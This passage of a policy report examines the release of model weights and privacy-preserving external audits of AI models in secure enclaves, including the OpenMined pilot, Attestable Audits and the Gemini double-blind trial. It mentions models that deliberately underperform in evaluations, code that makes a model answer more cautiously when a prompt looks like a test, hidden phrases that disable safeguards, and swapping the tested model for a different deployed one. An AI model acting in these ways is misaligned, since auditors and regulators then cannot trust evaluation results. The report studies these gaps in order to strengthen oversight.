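The argument starts from the unequal distribution of computing power. According to research cited by Gomes, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of them have regions with GPUs. Few other countries could train a frontier model. An open model lets a hospital or ministry in such a country run AI on its own machines and adapt it to local needs without sending data abroad. If open models become unavailable, Gomes expects people to turn to foreign cloud companies, smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers outside Western rules.

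Gomes cites three pieces of evidence. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025 despite export controls on chips. Gomes adds that closed models are also vulnerable to fine-tuning, as the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo shows.

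This evidence shows that people evade chip controls and workplace rules, but it doesn't measure what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights. DeepSeek's release is more relevant, because withholding weights achieves less if another developer publishes a comparable model.

Those who favour controlled release reply that published weights let malicious users remove a model's safeguards, turn its abilities into weapons and avoid accountability. They can also point out that an operator that discovers an attack made through its fine-tuning service can screen the data, retest the tuned models and close the attacker's account, while the developer of a downloaded model can do none of these things.

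Whether a developer should withhold a model's weights depends largely on which models are already available. If people can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding the weights does little for safety and makes some countries more dependent on foreign suppliers. If the model is the first with a dangerous ability, withholding the weights at least delays the spread of that ability. The developer can still publish them later, but it can't reverse a release.

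Gomes proposes distributing weights widely and putting the controls in the hardware. Chips would log large training runs and regularly report whether they comply with the rules. Chips that failed to report would lose some capabilities. The most capable models would run only on attested machines, which would prevent unauthorised copying. For those models, the proposal comes close to controlled release, and the remaining disagreement is over who should be in charge. Gomes wants regional bodies, for instance under the African Union or Mercosur, to check attestations so that wealthy countries don't hold all the power.

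Gomes accepts that older chips would stay outside these rules for years, the same gap that model locking leaves.

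## Giving auditors access that neither side can abuse

An auditor can test a model without holding its weights by sending questions over the network to the developer's machines and reading the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access and describes it as typical of current third-party evaluations. But the developer can then read every question (abuse 4) and could train its next model to answer them well.

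### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. Let *P<sub>M</sub>* be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R<sub>E</sub>* the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. *P<sub>E</sub>* and *R<sub>M</sub>* stand for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. A "mutual privacy problem" exists if

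*P<sub>M</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>E</sub>* ≠ ∅ and *P<sub>E</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>M</sub>* ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

The owner wants to hide the weights, architecture, training methods and details of its safeguards, since those details could help an attacker get around the safeguards. The evaluator may need some of the same things. Measuring the most harm a model could do requires a version without safeguards, and access to the model's internals allows stronger tests. The evaluator wants to hide its questions and perhaps its scoring method, but the owner wants to know what code will run next to its weights.

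Test questions can leak by accident, for instance from a developer's logs into its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Contracts and promises not to keep logs lower the risk, but an evaluator has to trust the developer to follow them. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, not the fully hidden ones.

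Some questions are also sensitive in themselves because they concern weapons or cyberattacks. A US government centre recently renamed CAISSI has worked with the company Scale AI on a test of 600 chemistry questions with harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale deliberately kept the questions away from models before the test.

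If the developer instead gave the evaluator the weights, this would protect the questions but expose the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark.

### A policy that both sides sign

Structured transparency, a framework from 2020, treats a test as a joint computation whose terms both sides fix in advance. The non-profit OpenMined has built software called PySyft to put it into practice. Whoever proposes a test attaches three sets of rules to the code. Input rules cover which model and data the code may use, runtime rules cover when and where it may run, and output rules cover who receives the results. For model M, a test might have these terms:

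```
JOB safety_test_of_M        runs only if developer AND auditor sign

  INPUT     weights         hash agreed, contents from the developer
            questions       hash agreed, contents from the auditor
            test code       hash agreed, both sides have read it

  RUNTIME   once, before the end of the test period
            in an enclave with the approved measurement
            no network connection except to the two parties

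  OUTPUT    answers and scores go to the auditor
            pass or fail goes to the developer
            then erase everything and shut down
```

Neither side can swap a file after signing, because its hash would no longer match. The worked policy for M also required deletion, but the operator could ignore that obligation. Here the deletion is part of the code that the enclave measures, so both sides can check it before they upload anything.

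This works easily if both sides can read all the code. Trask, Messing and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program, check that an enclave is running it, and each send it their balance. The program reports which of them is richer, deletes the balances and stops.

A model evaluation is harder because both the code that runs the model and the auditor's code may contain trade secrets. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list contains elementary operations, such as adding two matrices, and nothing that can send data over a network. A tool checks the hidden code against the list, and the other side sees the result along with the visible code.

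The list restricts where data can go, but not what the code computes. A developer could use permitted arithmetic to make the model answer more cautiously whenever a prompt looked like a test. The auditor would know that its questions hadn't leaked, but not whether the model had behaved as it does for customers.

### The 2024 pilot with stand-ins

OpenMined first tried the procedure across two organisations in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public substitutes for their secrets. GPT-2 replaced Anthropic's own models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential questions.

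Each organisation set up a server with its asset and a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test using the two mocks and submitted the code with its input, runtime and output rules. Both organisations read and signed the code. Their servers then sent the real assets through encrypted channels to an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave ran the test on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

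Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4%. People spent the rest of the time reading and approving.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that running the evaluation in the same exercise took "under two hours" once the model and the dataset were in the enclave. This is consistent with the 28 minutes in the first account, but it makes the computing sound slow. The itemised times are the better guide, because Beers and Toner cite OpenMined's report as their source and offer no measurement of their own.

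Both organisations could veto the test. The enclave hid the weights and the questions, but Anthropic could read the test code, and the researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture. Both sides relied on attestation services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft, so the company that owned the machine also helped to verify it. They could have used another verifier, but they would have had to trust that one too.

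### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from testing the model to the public's later use of it. The protocol has three steps, each in a fresh enclave that proves which code it is running before anyone sends it data.

1. **Preparation (optional).** The developer uploads the encrypted model *M*. The enclave makes a smaller version, *M<sub>q</sub>*, by storing each weight with fewer digits. It then publishes a signed statement that the model with hash *H*(*M<sub>q</sub>*) came from the one with hash *H*(*M*).
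2. **Audit.** The developer uploads *M<sub>q</sub>*, and the auditor uploads its test code and questions, which it has shown only to a regulator. The enclave runs the code in a sealed-off compartment and produces one overall result, *R*. It publishes *R* in a public log, in a signed statement with the hashes of the model, code and questions.
3. **Use.** An enclave that serves the public fetches these statements from the log and refuses to load any model whose hash doesn't match. With each answer, the user gets a signature that links the prompt, the answer, the model and its audit result.

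A user who gets a harmful answer from a model that passed its audit can therefore take signed evidence to the regulator.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The enclaves used ordinary processors, so the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They tested the model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, both in the enclaves and in three setups without them.

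| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct on general knowledge | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, one GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced speed by 10% on the same number of cores, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, part of which has to stay outside the enclave. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. Their stated ratio of 21.7 compares the GPU with 4 cores and no enclave. Most of the gap comes from using CPUs, and the GPU enclaves described earlier are far faster.

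Amazon both owned the machines and designed the enclave technology, whereas a dishonest cloud company using Intel or AMD enclaves would normally need the chip maker's help or a flaw in the chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' enclaves, so that readers could believe the result if they trusted any one of the makers. But the weights and the questions would be less safe, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

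### Testing Gemini in Google's data centre

The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, with questions that Google couldn't see. The model is one of the smaller ones in its family.

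One evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that its donors include employees of leading AI companies. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. These prompts had been held in reserve, so no model had ever processed them, and they covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

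The technical report *Double Blind Evals* has co-authors from Google, AVERI, MLCommons, the Singapore institute and OpenMined. It explains the method but gives no scores for the model. The weights and prompts went into an enclave on Google Cloud with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. PySyft ran code only after both sides had approved it. The only extra power given to the party that launches the enclave is the ability to switch it off.

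The trial fell short of the design in three respects. First, Gemini depends on Google's own software, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code or check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Second, the source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

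Google built the model, owned the machines, supplied the operating system and confirmed that the enclave was genuine. Trask and colleagues base the security of enclaves on the assumption that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude against the user. An evaluator who has to rely on the cloud company's verdict is in a weaker position. If Google had approved a machine with its protections switched off, AVERI could not have detected this independently.

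The trial still gave AVERI more protection than a promise not to keep logs. Prompts that stay in an enclave don't end up in ordinary logs, where somebody might later collect them for training, and a single curious employee would have had trouble reading them. But the trial didn't protect the evaluators if Google as a company decided to cheat. Google took much less risk, since its weights never left its own data centres.

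The evaluators could close much of this gap by checking Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures themselves, on an operating system they could rebuild. They could also ask to use a different cloud company, but then Google would have to worry about physical attacks by that company.

| | 2024 pilot | Attestable Audits | Gemini trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machines | Microsoft | Amazon | Google, also the developer |
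| Who could veto | Anthropic and the UK institute | Developer or auditor, by not uploading | Google and the evaluator |
| Hidden from the developer | Questions | Questions and test code | Prompts and answers |
| Hidden from the auditor | Weights | Weights | Weights and some of the code |
| Real secrets at stake | No | No | Yes |
| Main remaining trust | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services | Amazon as maker and owner | Google's attestation service, system builds and unseen code |

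Trask and colleagues say that most of the effort now goes into legal agreements and code review, so computing speed was not the main obstacle in the Gemini trial either. They hope for something as simple as the padlock that web browsers use to mark a secure connection. The trial used only one GPU, and they name clusters of many machines as the next step because the largest models need them.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

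A developer could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer may have a commercial reason to do so, because changes that make a model more useful can make it do worse in an audit. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about the model. A published commitment to the weights would work better because it is tied to one model.

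In the Gemini trial, Google chose the weights that went into the enclave. The published procedure has no step that compares them with the weights behind Google's public service, so the evaluators had to trust Google that they were the same. A year earlier, Beers and Toner had listed protection against swapped models among the features that OpenMined might add.

Of the three systems, only Attestable Audits connects the test to the answers people get, and only for users whose requests go to an enclave and whose software checks the signatures. Its preparation step also lets a developer have the compressed model *M<sub>q</sub>* audited and then deploy *M*, on the grounds that *M<sub>q</sub>* approximates *M*. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on general knowledge and the 16-bit model 58.9%, partly because the two runs allowed different lengths of text. A difference of that size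 could put one version above a danger threshold and the other below it.

The weights are only part of what a customer uses. Developers add hidden instructions and filters, and can change either without changing the weights. The signed audit result should therefore cover the instructions and filters too, and lapse whenever either changes.

A less demanding check might be possible where the public service doesn't run in enclaves. The *API-TAIL* check for swapped models needs the promised model's weights, but an auditor could run it in an enclave that already contains them, send in answers collected from the public service, and get back only the score. None of the three trials included this check.

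Proofs of inference could also provide the missing link. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that developers have their own reason to want this link, because it would help them notice insider tampering with a deployed model.

Even with identical weights, a test result may not predict how the model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, makes this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An enclave hides the test questions from the developer, but the model still has to read them. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations.

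### Looking inside the model

All three trials involved only sending prompts to the model and collecting its answers. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, this can't reliably detect suppressed abilities, hidden mechanisms (such as a secret phrase that switches off a model's safeguards) or dangerous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried inspecting a model inside enclaves. It used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, and vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations as each layer runs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that enclave protection on eight H200 GPUs slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% during inspection. McCann-Sayles and Verma both work at Tinfoil,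 which supplied the enclaves.

The difference comes from the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU. Normally the software limits traffic on that link by recording the GPU's operations once and replaying them with a single instruction per token. The inspection tool has to run between layers, which a recording doesn't allow, so the processor sends each instruction separately.

Another set of timings separates the cost of inspection from the cost of protection.

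| | Without enclave protection | With enclave protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds |
| With the inspection tool | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds |

Inspection in an enclave took almost five times as long as ordinary use without one, and inspection alone accounted for about two-thirds of the extra time. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to save some of that time by recording every layer except those under examination. The current speed seems acceptable for an audit, which needs far fewer answers than a public service.

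What an auditor may take away is a harder question. If *X* contains the inputs to one of the model's linear layers and *Y* the outputs, then *Y* = *XW*, and an auditor with enough independent rows can calculate

*W* = *X*<sup>−1</sup>*Y*.

An output rule that let auditors export raw activations would let them copy the model piece by piece (abuse 5). For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, they could calculate all 100 million weights, apart from rounding errors, from the activations on about 10,000 suitably varied tokens, which is only a few dozen pages of text.

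The safest rule is to analyse the activations inside the enclave and export only a summary. If each test exports a single 32-bit number, an auditor would need 250 billion tests to extract a one-terabyte model. But one number per test is little help to researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a compromise in which a standard interface would offer particular measurements without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much data leaves. According to the paper, the enclaves are ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested. Pour Demain has demonstrated such access controls, but on a model that anyone can download. No developer has yet opened a frontier model with secret weights to this kind of inspection in a published trial.

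### From voluntary access to required audits

When a test needs two signatures, the developer can block it by refusing to sign, and an enclave can't prevent that. Beers and Toner describe a 2023 study in which the video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers analyse its recommendation data. The researchers found that its algorithm didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion had approved the question and the code beforehand. The owner had that power in every OpenMined project up to then, so a company that expected an embarrassing answer could have refused. Beers and Toner conclude that privacy is no longer a sufficient excuse for refusing access and that legislation should back up important research.

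Most auditor access remains voluntary. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that, without uniform rules, evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice, and that evaluators often get limited access and little time.

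In March 2026 the US government centre now called CAISSI agreed to work with OpenMined on technical research into confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The results are meant to inform voluntary standards.

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving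 the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send the redacted report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not require such audits.

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) emphasises that the Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published safety framework. An auditor could do much of this by reading documents and interviewing staff, and Morrison Foerster's account of the duty mentions no right to query a model or inspect its internals. The depth of each audit will therefore depend partly on what the company has committed to in its framework.

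Signed test records would be useful even for an audit of paperwork. The frameworks must describe how a developer reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model. If the developer ran its tests in enclaves and logged the hashes, the auditor could confirm which weights the developer tested, with which questions and on what date. The auditor would still need separate evidence that the developer deployed those weights.
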